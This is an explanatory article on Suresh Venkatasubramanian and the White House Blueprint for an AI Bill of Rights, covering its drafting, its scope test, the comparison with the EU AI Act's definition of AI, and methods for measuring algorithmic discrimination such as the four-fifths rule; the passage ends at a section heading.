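# Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the 2023 Senate testimony

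## The White House post and how the Blueprint was written

Suresh Venkatasubramanian is a computer scientist at Brown University who studies how automated decisions affect people and whether those decisions are fair. From May 2021 to August 2022 he worked in the White House, where he helped write the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). The 73-page Blueprint describes five protections that people should have against harmful automated systems. It came out on 4 October 2022 and has no legal force. In March 2023 Venkatasubramanian told a Senate committee that Congress should turn the Blueprint's ideas into law.

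### From algorithms to the White House

According to *Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, a biography from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, he taught at the University of Utah before joining Brown. The US National Science Foundation gave him an early-career award for work on the geometry of probability. He also won awards for his work on privacy and on auditing black-box models, which are programs whose inputs and outputs outsiders can see but whose workings are hidden. He advised governments about such programs as a member of a research council for New York City's Failure to Appear tool, which estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date. He also served on a body that advised Philadelphia's courts and on a Utah commission on privacy and discrimination. From 2017 to 2021 he was on the board of the American Civil Liberties Union in Utah. By October 2022 he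 had studied the social effects of algorithms for almost a decade, he said in Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022).

An algorithm is a set of steps that turns an input into an output, such as a rule for adding up points on a loan application. In ordinary programming, a person writes those steps. In machine learning, the programmer writes a more general procedure and gives it examples, such as ten thousand old loans with a record of which borrowers repaid. The procedure adjusts a large number of weights until its outputs match the old results as closely as possible, and the adjusted weights then serve as the algorithm for new applicants. No person has written the rule that rejects an applicant, and flaws in the examples can pass into it. In his interview with Brown University, Venkatasubramanian gave the example of criminal justice, where a system that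 learns from past arrests reproduces the racial injustice in them, and wide use of the system spreads it.

His title at the White House was Assistant Director for Science and Justice. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown professor Suresh Venkatasubramanian tackles societal impact of computer science*, his job was to coordinate the federal government's work on technology and keep its policy guidelines consistent. The student newspaper gave 15 August as his official last day. That fits what he told Hendrix (2022) in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, an interview from the week after the Blueprint was published, where he said he joined in May 2021 and left in August 2022. An October 2023 post on the Computing Community Consortium's CCC Blog says he left "in August" without giving a year, which readers could easily mistake for August 2023, when he had already been back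 at Brown for a year.

Congress created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), where Venkatasubramanian worked, in 1976. It advises the president and the president's staff on scientific and technical matters, coordinates science policy between agencies, and helps with the yearly review of federal research budgets. It cannot make laws or regulations. Congress passes statutes, and regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission write binding rules under them. A president can also issue executive orders, which federal agencies must carry out as far as the Constitution and the statutes allow. Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, for example, laid down principles for the government's own use of AI. The Blueprint is a white paper, a report in which an office sets out its view or a proposal, and is much weaker than a statute, regulation or executive order. Even talking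 with regulators was awkward for the drafters. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that OSTP's staff needed lawyers present the whole time.

### A year of consultation and drafting

The public part of the work began on 8 October 2021, when *WIRED* published an opinion piece by Eric Lander, then director of OSTP, and Alondra Nelson, his deputy for science and society. In *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, Lander and Nelson (2021) noted that Americans wrote down a list of rights soon after ratifying the Constitution, to guard against the powerful government they had just created. They argued that Americans now needed a similar list to guard against powerful technologies. They cited facial recognition that had led to wrongful arrests, and health-care algorithms that had understated the severity of kidney disease in African Americans, which kept some of them from getting transplants.

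Lander and Nelson proposed four rights for discussion. People would have a right to know when and how AI influences a decision that affects their civil rights, and a right to meaningful recourse if an algorithm harms them. They would also have a right to be free from AI that nobody has carefully audited for accuracy and bias, and from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance at home, at work and in their community. To enforce these rights, the government might refuse to buy products that violate them, put conditions on its contractors, or adopt new laws. Work inside the office had probably begun by then, in about August 2021, since Brown University counts 14 months of research and collaboration up to October 2022.

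On the day of the op-ed, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Request for Information on Public and Private Sector Uses of Biometric Technologies* (2021) in the government's official journal, inviting written evidence from anyone until 15 January 2022. OSTP defined biometric information as any measurement of a person's body or behaviour, from fingerprints and DNA to gait and voice. Some respondents objected that this definition was too broad. Lawmakers and the public had mostly argued about facial recognition as a way of identifying people. OSTP also asked about other uses, including buildings that admit tenants by their faces, employers who analyse applicants' voices for signs of trustworthiness, and software that monitors students during online exams. It requested error rates and the data and measurement set-up behind them, evidence of harms and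 benefits, and the rules that organisations already followed. The notice listed Venkatasubramanian as the contact for questions, which is the most direct documentary evidence of his role in the process.

OSTP then had the replies analysed... by outsiders at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research body.

In *Synopsis of Responses to OSTP's Request for Information*, Olszewski, Van Pay and colleagues (2022) counted 130 submissions, totalling more than 1,000 pages. Industry sent 47 of them, non-profit and advocacy groups 38, and academics 26. The institute also ran two online listening sessions, on 18 and 29 November 2021, where speakers had two minutes per turn. Industry made up the largest group in the audience, with 71 of 225 people, but only 10 of the 53 speakers. Civil society and advocacy groups supplied 28 speakers, and four spoke as private citizens. The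 White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) put attendance at more than 300 in its own account, *Listening to the American People*, perhaps because it counted people twice if they came to both sessions.

The synopsis is weak evidence about the technology because Olszewski and colleagues, as they acknowledged, accepted every statement without checking it. One speaker described ride-share drivers who could not log in to work because face recognition failed in dim light. That may well happen, but the synopsis doesn't show how often. It is better evidence of what people wanted. Respondents from every camp asked the government to build on existing law and to write rules for well-defined uses of a technology instead of for the technology itself.

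The six public panels took place online between 15 and 23 November 2021 and covered consumer rights, criminal justice, equal opportunity, AI and democratic values, social welfare, and health care. *OSTP Announces Public Events in November to Engage the American Public* (2021) lists the programme, with an outside co-host for each panel. The panelists included both people who sell automated systems and people who have to live with them. Frida Polli, chief executive of the hiring-software firm pymetrics, shared a panel with Fabian Rogers of a New York tenants' association, and the head of the identity-checking company ID.me shared one with a legal aid lawyer from Philadelphia.

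OSTP also met privately with companies and business groups, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce, and with the American Civil Liberties Union, the Legal Aid Society and groups that organise warehouse workers. Venkatasubramanian spoke warmly to Hendrix of a group of high-school students who campaigned on these issues, most likely Encode Justice, a youth organisation on OSTP's list of meetings. OSTP says only some of the listed meetings were about the Blueprint and others gave useful general background, so being on the list does not mean that a group contributed to the text.

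Much of the remaining work went on inside government, and the main evidence for it is Venkatasubramanian's recollection. He told Hendrix that agencies talked to OSTP throughout the drafting, and that the team would try out ideas from the draft on an agency to see whether they made sense for its work. He called this dogfooding, the software industry's word for using one's own product before selling it. He described these trials as initial checks, not proof that the advice would work in every sector. The drafters also had to learn who was responsible for what. In hiring alone, the Department of Labor and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination, have authority over different parts of the process and hand cases off to each other. He told Brown University that advice suited to a medical diagnostic tool doesn't really work for a courtroom tool.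 Some people in government asked at first why the drafters were so negative about technology, and it took time to make everyone comfortable with the text.

The consultation influenced the main headings less than one might expect, because the four rights in the op-ed, which Lander and Nelson published before any replies came in, already cover most of the ground of the five final principles. Two differences do seem to come from the consultation. The op-ed doesn't mention opting out of an automated system in favour of a person, but panellists on equal opportunity and on social welfare asked for that option, and it became part of the fifth principle. Respondents to the biometrics request wanted people to have "ownership and agency" over their data, and the third principle as OSTP published it includes agency but not ownership. These similarities are only suggestive, since the drafters could have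 had the same ideas independently.

### Who wrote it

OSTP published the Blueprint without personal bylines. Three officials signed the post that launched it: Alondra Nelson, deputy director for science and society; Sorelle Friedler, assistant director for data and democracy; and Ami Fields-Meyer, chief of staff of Nelson's division. TIME's *Alondra Nelson* credits Nelson with overseeing the release, but calls her the director of OSTP, which is not the title she used in the launch post. Venkatasubramanian had left seven weeks before the release and came back to Washington for the ceremony.

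Venkatasubramanian describes his part modestly. He spoke to Hendrix of "a whole team of us", and in his Senate testimony (Venkatasubramanian, 2023) he said that developing the Blueprint was in his portfolio. The IAPP biography says he "helped co-author" it, which seems about right, and no available account assigns him a particular chapter or sentence. OSTP acknowledged that the Blueprint is related to the Fair Information Practice Principles, a set of rules for handling personal records that dates to a 1973 government advisory report. As he was one of the drafters, his interviews are good evidence of what they meant, but the text is weaker evidence of his personal views because it had to be acceptable to agencies across the government.

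### What the document contains

In November 2021 OSTP was still calling the project a Bill of Rights for an Automated Society. By publication the title had acquired both "AI" and the more cautious "Blueprint", after what Venkatasubramanian drily described to Hendrix as one or two discussions. The five principles, in the order and under the names that OSTP gave them, come to this:

1. Safe and effective systems: people should have protection from systems that are dangerous or do not work.
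2. Algorithmic discrimination protections: algorithms should not discriminate, and those who design and use them should do so equitably.
3. Data privacy: people should have built-in protection from abusive data practices, and a say in how others use data about them.
4. Notice and explanation: people should know when an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributes to outcomes that affect them.
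5. Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback: people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can quickly put a problem right.

The full statement of these principles takes up only three pages. It follows a legal notice, a foreword, and a short account of the consultation. The next four pages explain how to apply the principles, with a test for which systems they cover, a note on existing law, and definitions.

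The Technical Companion starts on page 12 and takes up more than half of the document. It has a chapter for each principle, and each chapter has the same three parts. The first uses cases of harm to explain why the principle matters. The chapter on safe and effective systems, for example, describes a company that put AI-powered cameras in its delivery vans. The system marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, which cost them bonuses. The second part lists what people should expect of an automated system, in enough detail for a developer or an agency to act on. In the same chapter, the list starts with consulting the public before a system goes into use. The third part describes laws, policies and technical methods that already put the principle into practice. An appendix then gives examples of automated systems and a record of the consultation.

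Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that the paper ran to 73 pages instead of five because of this material. The drafters included examples of existing practice to answer in advance the complaint that they were asking for something unrealistic.

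## Which systems the Blueprint covers

The Blueprint's five principles apply to (1) automated systems that (2) "have the potential to meaningfully impact" the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. This two-part test appears in the White House's *Applying the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The Blueprint does not define artificial intelligence, and its protections do not depend on whether a system counts as AI.

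The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy defined an automated system as, roughly, any software or process that uses computation to make decisions, help people make them, collect data or otherwise deal with people. It left out passive infrastructure such as web hosting and data storage. Most software that touches people's lives therefore passes the first part, and the real sorting happens in the second, where the White House named three groups of interests:

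- Civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. These include free speech, voting, and protection from discrimination, excessive punishment and unlawful surveillance, whether by the government or by a company.
- Equal opportunities, including fair access to education, housing, credit and jobs.
- Access to critical resources or services, such as health care, financial services, safety, social services, government benefits, and honest information about goods and services.

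The test requires only the potential for an effect, so the Blueprint covers a hospital's new triage program from its first day, before it has harmed anyone. Effects on communities count as well as effects on individuals.

### The case against defining AI

Venkatasubramanian gave the reasons for this approach in his 2022 interview with Hendrix. Set out as an argument, they come to this:

1. What people call AI changes with fashion and with their interests.
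2. A simple program can do as much harm as an advanced one.
3. The government can properly ask who is getting hurt, but it shouldn't be in the business of defining AI.
4. So the scope of the protections should follow a system's effects on people, whatever technique it uses.

He recalled a time when AI was out of fashion and nobody in computer science wanted the label. Researchers said they were doing computer vision or machine learning, not AI. His best example of how interests affect the label was logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each number describing a case by a weight, adds the results to get a score z, and converts z into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

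Suppose a lender fits a logistic regression to its old loans and gets z = 1 − 0.8m, where m is the number of payments an applicant has missed. The estimated chance of repayment is 73% with no missed payments and 35% with two. This is machine learning because a computer learned the weights from examples, yet the rule fits in one spreadsheet cell. Venkatasubramanian said logistic regression "could be AI if you want to sell" and something else if you would rather not talk about it.

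He had federal agencies in mind. An executive order from the Trump administration had told them to list their uses of AI, but they were slow to answer and reported little. He thought this was partly because a large agency often doesn't know what software its lower levels use. But he also answered "Absolutely" when Hendrix asked whether people could evade such a request by calling a system something else.

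His other example was a dispute over the definition of biometrics. OSTP defined the term broadly in its 2021 request for evidence because, he said, it was interested in effects on people. He remembered many angry replies saying that the field already had a definition and OSTP had no right to ignore it. He concluded that people fight over definitions because they have a stake in the result.

That is only his account, and the objectors may have had a better point than he allowed. Matching a face to a passport photo and reading emotions from a face are different tasks, and evidence about one is little help in judging the other. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, defines biometric data broadly enough to include behaviour, but it has separate definitions for identification, verification, emotion recognition and sorting people into categories, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI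 Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke. OSTP could have kept its wide scope and still made these distinctions.

The claim about simple programs has good support. Alex Engler, who studied algorithm policy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, pointed out in the same interview that many models for mortgages, car loans and property appraisal are far simpler than the systems that generate images or text. Some of the models used to decide who gets a loan are decision trees, chains of if-then questions that someone could write in Excel.

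The argument is a good case against using "AI" as the boundary, but it is less clear why the boundary should then be automation. A clerk who applies a bad rule from a paper manual can do the same harm as a program that applies it, and Engler said that every serious algorithmic harm he had looked at involved both software and people. Harlan Yu, director of the technology and civil rights group Upturn, went further in *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a public discussion held by the Brookings Institution in December 2022. He argued that these are really housing, employment and health-care issues, and that treating them as AI issues hides many of the possible solutions. The best reason for singling out automation is probably scale, because a program repeats its mistake in every case it handles, often with nobody present who could notice. But that reason doesn't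 follow from Venkatasubramanian's argument and has to be added to it.

### Five hard cases

The Blueprint covers a spreadsheet formula that sets welfare benefits, because the formula is automated and government benefits are on the list of protected interests. Yu described a state system that allowed a disabled person 15 hours of home care when that person needed 40 to survive. The effect on that person is the same whether the system uses a neural network or a formula. The White House's *Examples of Automated Systems*, an appendix to the Blueprint, includes systems that make benefits decisions and tools that only collect or match records for the officials who decide.

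The Blueprint can cover the same code in one use and not in another. A spam filter is automated, but keeping advertisements out of someone's inbox hardly affects any of the interests the Blueprint protects. If a similar filter screened the address where tenants send appeals against eviction, it could cause someone to lose their home. If it removed posts from a social network, it would resemble the content moderation tools that the White House listed under free speech.

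One of Venkatasubramanian's examples was software that interprets DNA mixtures. A sample from a door handle may contain DNA from several people, and the software tries to separate their profiles. He said the line between forensic science and AI was "blurring rapidly" here, so a law about AI would invite an argument over whether a product counts as AI. The two-part test makes that argument unnecessary, because a false match can put someone in prison. However, the Blueprint's legal notice seems to exempt law enforcement from the principles, as Yu complained.

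It is harder to say whether the Blueprint covers general chatbots. It came out eight weeks before ChatGPT, and its appendix includes no such product, although the White House wrote that the scope includes systems that "may not yet exist". Anyone can ask a chatbot about a medicine, a debt or a visa, so every copy has the potential to affect someone's access to something important. On a strict reading, all general chatbots are therefore in scope, even those that people use only to write poems. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that what matters is the technology in its context, which suggests a narrower reading that includes a chatbot advising claimants at a benefits office but not a poem generator. Under that reading, the company that trained the model can't tell whether it has to do anything, because its customers choose the context.

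The Blueprint leaves open whether it covers an AI coding agent, a program that writes, runs and corrects software with little supervision. If an agent produces a new benefits formula, the formula is an automated system and is covered in its own right. The test isn't limited to direct effects, so the agent could be covered too, but if indirect effects are enough, ordinary programming tools would also be covered, which would be absurd. A sensible reading might include the agent when it makes the choices that affect people, for example by setting the income limit or changing the live payment system.

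### Vague, wide and hard to predict

Whether the Blueprint covers the chatbot and the coding agent depends on what "meaningfully impact" means. The test sets no threshold for how many people a system must affect, how badly, or how likely the effect must be. A wrong estimate of a house's value on a property website might annoy the owner or might prevent a sale. The White House listed such estimates in the appendix, along with wellness apps, smart home systems and traffic controls. One entry there covers any system with "meaningful potential" to lead to algorithmic discrimination, again without explaining "meaningful".

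Breadth is a separate problem, because rules strict enough for predictive policing would heavily burden the maker of a wellness app, and relaxing them to suit the app would make them largely ineffective for policing.

A firm also needs to know in advance whether a rule applies to it. If the rule defines systems by technique, an engineer can at least inspect the code before the product goes on sale. Under the two-part test, the answer can change while the code stays the same, for example if a company sells a scoring program for mailing lists and a landlord starts using it to screen tenants.

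The Blueprint answers the complaint about breadth by saying that any measures taken "should be proportionate with the extent and nature of the harm", or of the risk of harm. The maker of the wellness app might then need only a few tests and a clear notice, while a court's risk assessment would need much more. This is a good answer, since a system can be covered without its maker having to do much.

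It is a weaker answer to the complaints about vagueness and prediction. A firm no longer has to guess whether the protections apply, but it must guess how much they require, and a regulator may later disagree. That was acceptable in the Blueprint because it is voluntary and nobody faces a fine for guessing wrong. Legislators who copied the test into a statute would have to add something, such as a list of covered uses or a regulator with the power to decide. Later federal memoranda included such lists, first of "rights-impacting" AI and then of "high-impact" AI. Engler preferred to leave the decision to the agency responsible for each sector, which knows what matters there. But he told the Brookings Institution audience that under this approach, if an agency doesn't want to act, "you get nothing."

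### The European Union's definition

Venkatasubramanian thought the EU was making a big mistake by defining AI. In October 2022, he predicted that Europeans would "get themselves in knots they cannot untangle themselves from." EU legislators had argued about the definition for more than a year without settling it.

They settled it, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under Article 3(1), an AI system runs on machines, works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after release, and has explicit or implicit objectives. It also "infers" from its input how to produce a result, for example a decision, a prediction or a piece of text, that can affect its surroundings. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides this definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. For example, all software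 runs on machines, a program that turns typed input into a recommendation on its own is autonomous enough, and adaptation is optional.

That leaves inference as nearly the only test of whether a system counts as AI. According to the Commission, a system can infer because its makers used machine learning, or because they encoded human knowledge from which it draws conclusions. But the Act isn't supposed to apply to systems that only follow rules written by people, and encoded knowledge often consists of such rules. The Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI, although experts supplied their rules, and excludes ordinary spreadsheets. It lists search methods as AI techniques but excludes a traditional chess program, which searches through possible moves. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, found no obvious logic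 behind the examples.

Logistic regression became the main point of dispute. The Commission wrote that systems which improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression", are outside the definition. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the financial sector, particularly banks, had asked for this exclusion. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the exclusion covers only software that makes calculations more efficient, and that logistic regression used to decide who gets public assistance is still AI under the Act.

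The ICCL's reading is better for decisions about people, because the Commission itself distinguishes faster computation from changes to a decision-making model. But the guidelines are badly drafted. The Commission suggested that many years of use is one sign that a technique is mere "basic data processing", and the ICCL fairly replied that age should be irrelevant. These criticisms date from February 2025, when the Commission first released the guidelines. The passages were still there when it formally adopted the guidelines in July.

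On the ICCL's reading, the lender's formula from earlier is AI if a computer learned the weight of 0.8 from old loans, but an ordinary rule outside the Act if a manager picked 0.8 because it seemed about right. A boundary of this kind is odd because the applicant gets the same answer either way, and the manager's version may well be less accurate.

In practice, the EU's AI Act and the Blueprint are closer than Venkatasubramanian's criticism suggests. The Act's definition of AI determines only whether a system falls under the Act, and the heaviest duties depend on what people use the system for. Engler noticed in 2022 that the EU's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and public benefits, looked much like the Blueprint's. The European Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements. Under its guidelines, for example, a spam filter that learned from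 labelled emails counts as AI but usually has no requirements to meet. The Act has a separate chapter for models with many possible uses, which fit the Blueprint's two-part test awkwardly.

The definition is a serious problem only where a harmful system, such as the benefits formula, doesn't count as AI. Even then, European data-protection law may help, since it restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, whatever technique is used. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to a credit agency that only calculated a probability and left the lending decision to a bank. European courts have been able to apply the term "significantly", although it is about as vague as "meaningfully".

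The prediction was about half right. Europeans did struggle with the definition, over the same example Venkatasubramanian had used, but that hasn't stopped the law. The definition has applied since 2 February 2025, together with the Act's bans on certain practices. When legislators amended the Act in July 2026, they left Article 3(1) unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the amendments gave companies more time to meet certain obligations, and that the Commission had also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Much of the Act has therefore not really been tested in practice. The Commission's guidelines on the definition aren't binding either, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

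Two cases from Bulgaria may give the Court a chance to start. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes a customer who didn't pay his telephone bills and who argues that the company's automatic calculation of fees falls under the Act's right to an explanation. If he is right, the Act covers something close to ordinary billing arithmetic. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, thinks neither case can succeed on that right yet.

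The other case, still pending in August 2026, is a dispute between two insurers. A court-appointed expert wrote his report using software that, in the referring court's words, "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence", and the court has asked whether such software is high-risk. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* concludes that on a literal reading it isn't, because the high-risk category covers tools for judges and the expert is not a judge. It adds that it is hard to see why the risk of error should depend on who runs the software, when the output ends up in the same judgment.

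## Algorithmic discrimination: definition, measurement and dispute

The Blueprint's second principle is protection from algorithmic discrimination. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) defined this as occurring when automated systems "contribute to unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavour people based on race, sex, disability or another legally protected characteristic. Later executive orders and state laws reused the definition. OSTP distinguished this from the engineering sense of the word, in which a model discriminates whenever it tells one kind of item from another, as a spam filter is meant to.

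### The definition, phrase by phrase

"Contribute to" means that the system need not be the only cause of the harm. In one of OSTP's examples, an officer at an American airport looks at a passenger and chooses a male or female setting on the body scanner, which then flags transgender travellers for extra screening more often than others. The officer's guess and the software together produce that result. But the phrase doesn't set a minimum contribution, so a program that supplied one minor item in a large case file has arguably contributed too.

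"Different treatment" means treating people differently because of who they are. For example, more than 500 American universities used a model with race as an input to predict which students would drop out. It rated some Black students as high-risk up to four times as often as otherwise similar white students. "Impacts" covers a rule that is the same for everyone but disadvantages one group more. A lender's pricing system used applicants' education and job history, and was much more likely to charge higher prices to people who had attended a historically Black college, after allowing for other credit-related factors.

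The hardest word in the definition is "unjustified". A fire department's strength test may reject more women than men and still be fair if firefighters need that much strength. OSTP did not say what counts as a good enough reason or who decides. It asked only that whoever runs a system document each disparity and justify continuing to use the system.

In the Blueprint's definition of algorithmic discrimination, "based on" fits awkwardly with "impacts". It suggests that race or sex is the reason for the outcome, but an impact can be unequal even when neither a person nor the code uses race as a factor. The Blueprint's examples show that OSTP meant to include such cases, but a lawyer defending a company would probably argue for the narrower reading.

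The protected characteristics are race, colour, ethnicity, national origin, religion, age, disability, genetic information, veteran status, sex and any other characteristic protected by law. Sex here includes pregnancy, sexual orientation, gender identity and intersex status. Poverty is not listed, so a program that disadvantages poor applicants of every race doesn't fit the definition of algorithmic discrimination on that ground alone. However, OSTP's separate definition of equity includes poor people and rural residents, so designers should consider them when they assess a system.

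OSTP wrote that algorithmic discrimination "may violate legal protections", depending on the circumstances. It acknowledged that some of its expectations go further than existing law. Proving that a system fits the definition is therefore not necessarily enough to win in court.

### Three neighbouring ideas

Statistical bias is a systematic error in a measurement or estimate. A bathroom scale that adds two kilograms to everybody's weight is biased but does not discriminate against anyone. Conversely, a model can predict its target accurately for every group and still discriminate because its makers chose the wrong target.

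Disparate treatment is the American legal term for intentional or direct discrimination, such as an employer throwing away applications from women. Disparate impact is the legal idea that a neutral-looking rule can discriminate through its unequal effects. The idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court stopped a power company from requiring high-school diplomas and intelligence-test scores that were closely correlated with race. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991.

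An unequal effect doesn't settle such a case. National Law Review's *EEOC Moves to Revoke Long-Standing Guidance on Criminal Background Checks* sets out the usual three steps:

1. The worker identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by pointing to an alternative that discriminates less.

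OSTP's definition of algorithmic discrimination covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact, but only where an automated system contributes to them. It also extends beyond employment to areas where the law on disparate impact is weaker or missing.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted guidelines on how employers select workers. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, disparate impact is suspected if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's.

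Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer selects 50 of the men and 30 of the women.

- Men's selection rate: 50/100 = 0.5
- Women's selection rate: 30/100 = 0.3
- Ratio: 0.3/0.5 = 0.6

The ratio is below 0.8, so the employer fails. It would have had to select 40 women to pass.

The ratio shows that women did much worse than men in this round of hiring, but not why. The test may have been unfair, or the men who applied may have had more relevant experience. The ratio also doesn't account for luck. With 100 applicants of each sex, a gap this large would come up only about four times in a thousand if men and women had the same chance of being selected. But the ratio is also 0.6 when an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, and that gap could easily be luck.

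The result also depends on which outcome goes into the formula. If a bank approves 99% of white applicants and 98% of Black applicants, the ratio of approval rates is about 0.99, which is close to parity, but the bank rejects Black applicants twice as often as white applicants.

For these reasons the rule is reasonably good at flagging possible discrimination but poor at establishing it. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that computer scientists have confused the rule with disparate impact itself. The rule is only one part of disparate impact law, but researchers turned it into a "disparate impact metric" and built it into popular fairness-checking software. An engineer whose model scores 0.81 on such software may think the model is legal, but a court would still ask about the business reason for using it and the alternatives.

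### Testing the data instead of the algorithm

Some of that criticism applies to *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014), an early paper that Venkatasubramanian wrote with four colleagues, including Sorelle Friedler, who later co-signed the Blueprint's launch post. The paper uses the four-fifths rule as its definition of disparate impact, although it notes that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula" and that business necessity can excuse an unequal result.

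"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact", a 2015 paper Venkatasubramanian co-wrote, proposes a test for outsiders who suspect an employer's algorithm of discrimination but aren't allowed to see it. The test examines the data that goes into the algorithm. An algorithm that reads everything in an application except the applicant's sex can treat men and women very differently only if sex can be worked out from the rest of the application.

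To make this precise, they scored the guesser by its balanced error rate, which is the average of the share of men it mistakes for women and the share of women it mistakes for men. Tossing a coin gives 0.5, and perfect guessing gives 0.

The employer from the example shows how this connects to the four-fifths rule. Suppose someone knows only whether each applicant got the job, and guesses "man" for everyone selected and "woman" for everyone rejected. The guesses are wrong for the 50% of men whom the employer rejected and the 30% of women whom it selected, so the balanced error rate is (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4. This is lower than the 0.5 expected from a coin flip because the employer selected men at a higher rate than women.

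Now let β be the share of women selected. At a ratio of exactly 0.8, the share of men selected is β/0.8, or 1.25β. The same guesser is wrong about 1 − 1.25β of the men and β of the women, which gives

balanced error rate = (1 − 1.25β + β)/2 = 1/2 − β/8.

If an employer selects 30% of the women (β = 0.3), the threshold is an error rate of 0.4625. If even the best possible guesser of sex has a higher error rate, the employer cannot break the four-fifths rule using this data, and the outsider can certify the data without seeing the algorithm. In practice the outsider trains a machine-learning program to guess sex and uses its error rate. A more sophisticated program is a more sensitive detector, so progress in machine learning helps the outsider as well as the employer.

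Feldman and colleagues also proposed a way to repair data that fails. They replace each person's score with the one at the same rank in a common distribution that lies between those of the groups. In their invented example, women average 550 on a school test and men 400, and the women's scores vary more. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 rank equally high in their groups, so both get 625. The order within each group stays the same, but the score no longer reveals anyone's sex. A user who finds this too drastic can move the scores only part of the way.

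They tried the method on three datasets, all of which violated the four-fifths rule before repair. On census-type records of 48,842 people, where the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, a full repair for sex lowered accuracy only from about 74% to 72%, with high and low earners weighted equally. On 1,000 German credit records, with people divided at age 25, accuracy fell from about 72% to 50%, no better than chance. The loss of accuracy evidently depends heavily on the data, and two datasets can't show which result is typical. The third dataset consisted of 118 firefighters' promotion exams from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the 2009 Supreme Court case.

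The method has several limits:

- The certificate weakens as the employer gets choosier. Suppose the best guesser's error rate is 0.47. An employer who selects 30% of the women can then select at most 36% of the men, a ratio of 0.83. But an employer who selects 10% of the women could select 16% of the men from the same data, a ratio of only 0.63.
- The certificate is only as good as the guesser. If the auditor's program misses a pattern, the employer's program may still find it.
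- The repair works only on numbers and ordered categories. Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered ones, such as type of occupation, before they began.
- The method takes past outcomes as correct. If managers used to reject good women, a repaired model may still learn from those rejections, and its measured accuracy will reward it for agreeing with them.

The legal difficulty is more serious, because repairing a score means changing it according to the person's group, which looks a lot like disparate treatment. In *Ricci*, New Haven threw out exam results because too few minority candidates did well, and the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of those who had passed. Feldman and colleagues acknowledged this circularity but did not mention the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex. An American employer could probably use the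 certificate but not the repair.

### How bias gets in

OSTP described a hiring tool that learned from the features of a company's existing employees, who were mostly men. The tool marked down any résumé with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It had been trained to pick out features that distinguish the people the company hired from everyone else, and the word "women's" is rare on the résumés of a mostly male workforce. Removing the field for an applicant's sex wouldn't have helped, because the word is a proxy, meaning data that stands in for the missing field. The test from Feldman and colleagues can detect this kind of proxy.

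In the other standard example, the fault was in the choice of what to predict. American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to find patients who would benefit from extra help, such as more appointments and a dedicated nurse. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. It didn't use race. In his Senate testimony, Venkatasubramanian described it somewhat loosely as a system to predict the effectiveness of health interventions.

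Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues tested this algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using the algorithm's scores and measures of actual health for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one large hospital. They compared Black and white patients with the same score, who should have been about equally ill if the score measured need. At the level where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients.

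The disparity arose because Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on white patients who were just as ill. The algorithm predicted cost well, but cost was a poor measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also showed that the bias shrinks when the algorithm predicts something closer to need, such as active chronic conditions or the avoidable costs of emergency visits.

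This is stronger evidence than most of the Blueprint's examples because it compares the algorithm's output with an independent measure of what the output was supposed to represent. The data come from one hospital, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the mistake was in the algorithm's design and would recur wherever it was used. The evidence in the hiring case is much weaker. OSTP gave no number of applicants and no error rate, so the case shows how discrimination can happen but little about how often it does.

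### What OSTP asked for

OSTP set out its expectations roughly in the order in which a developer would meet them:

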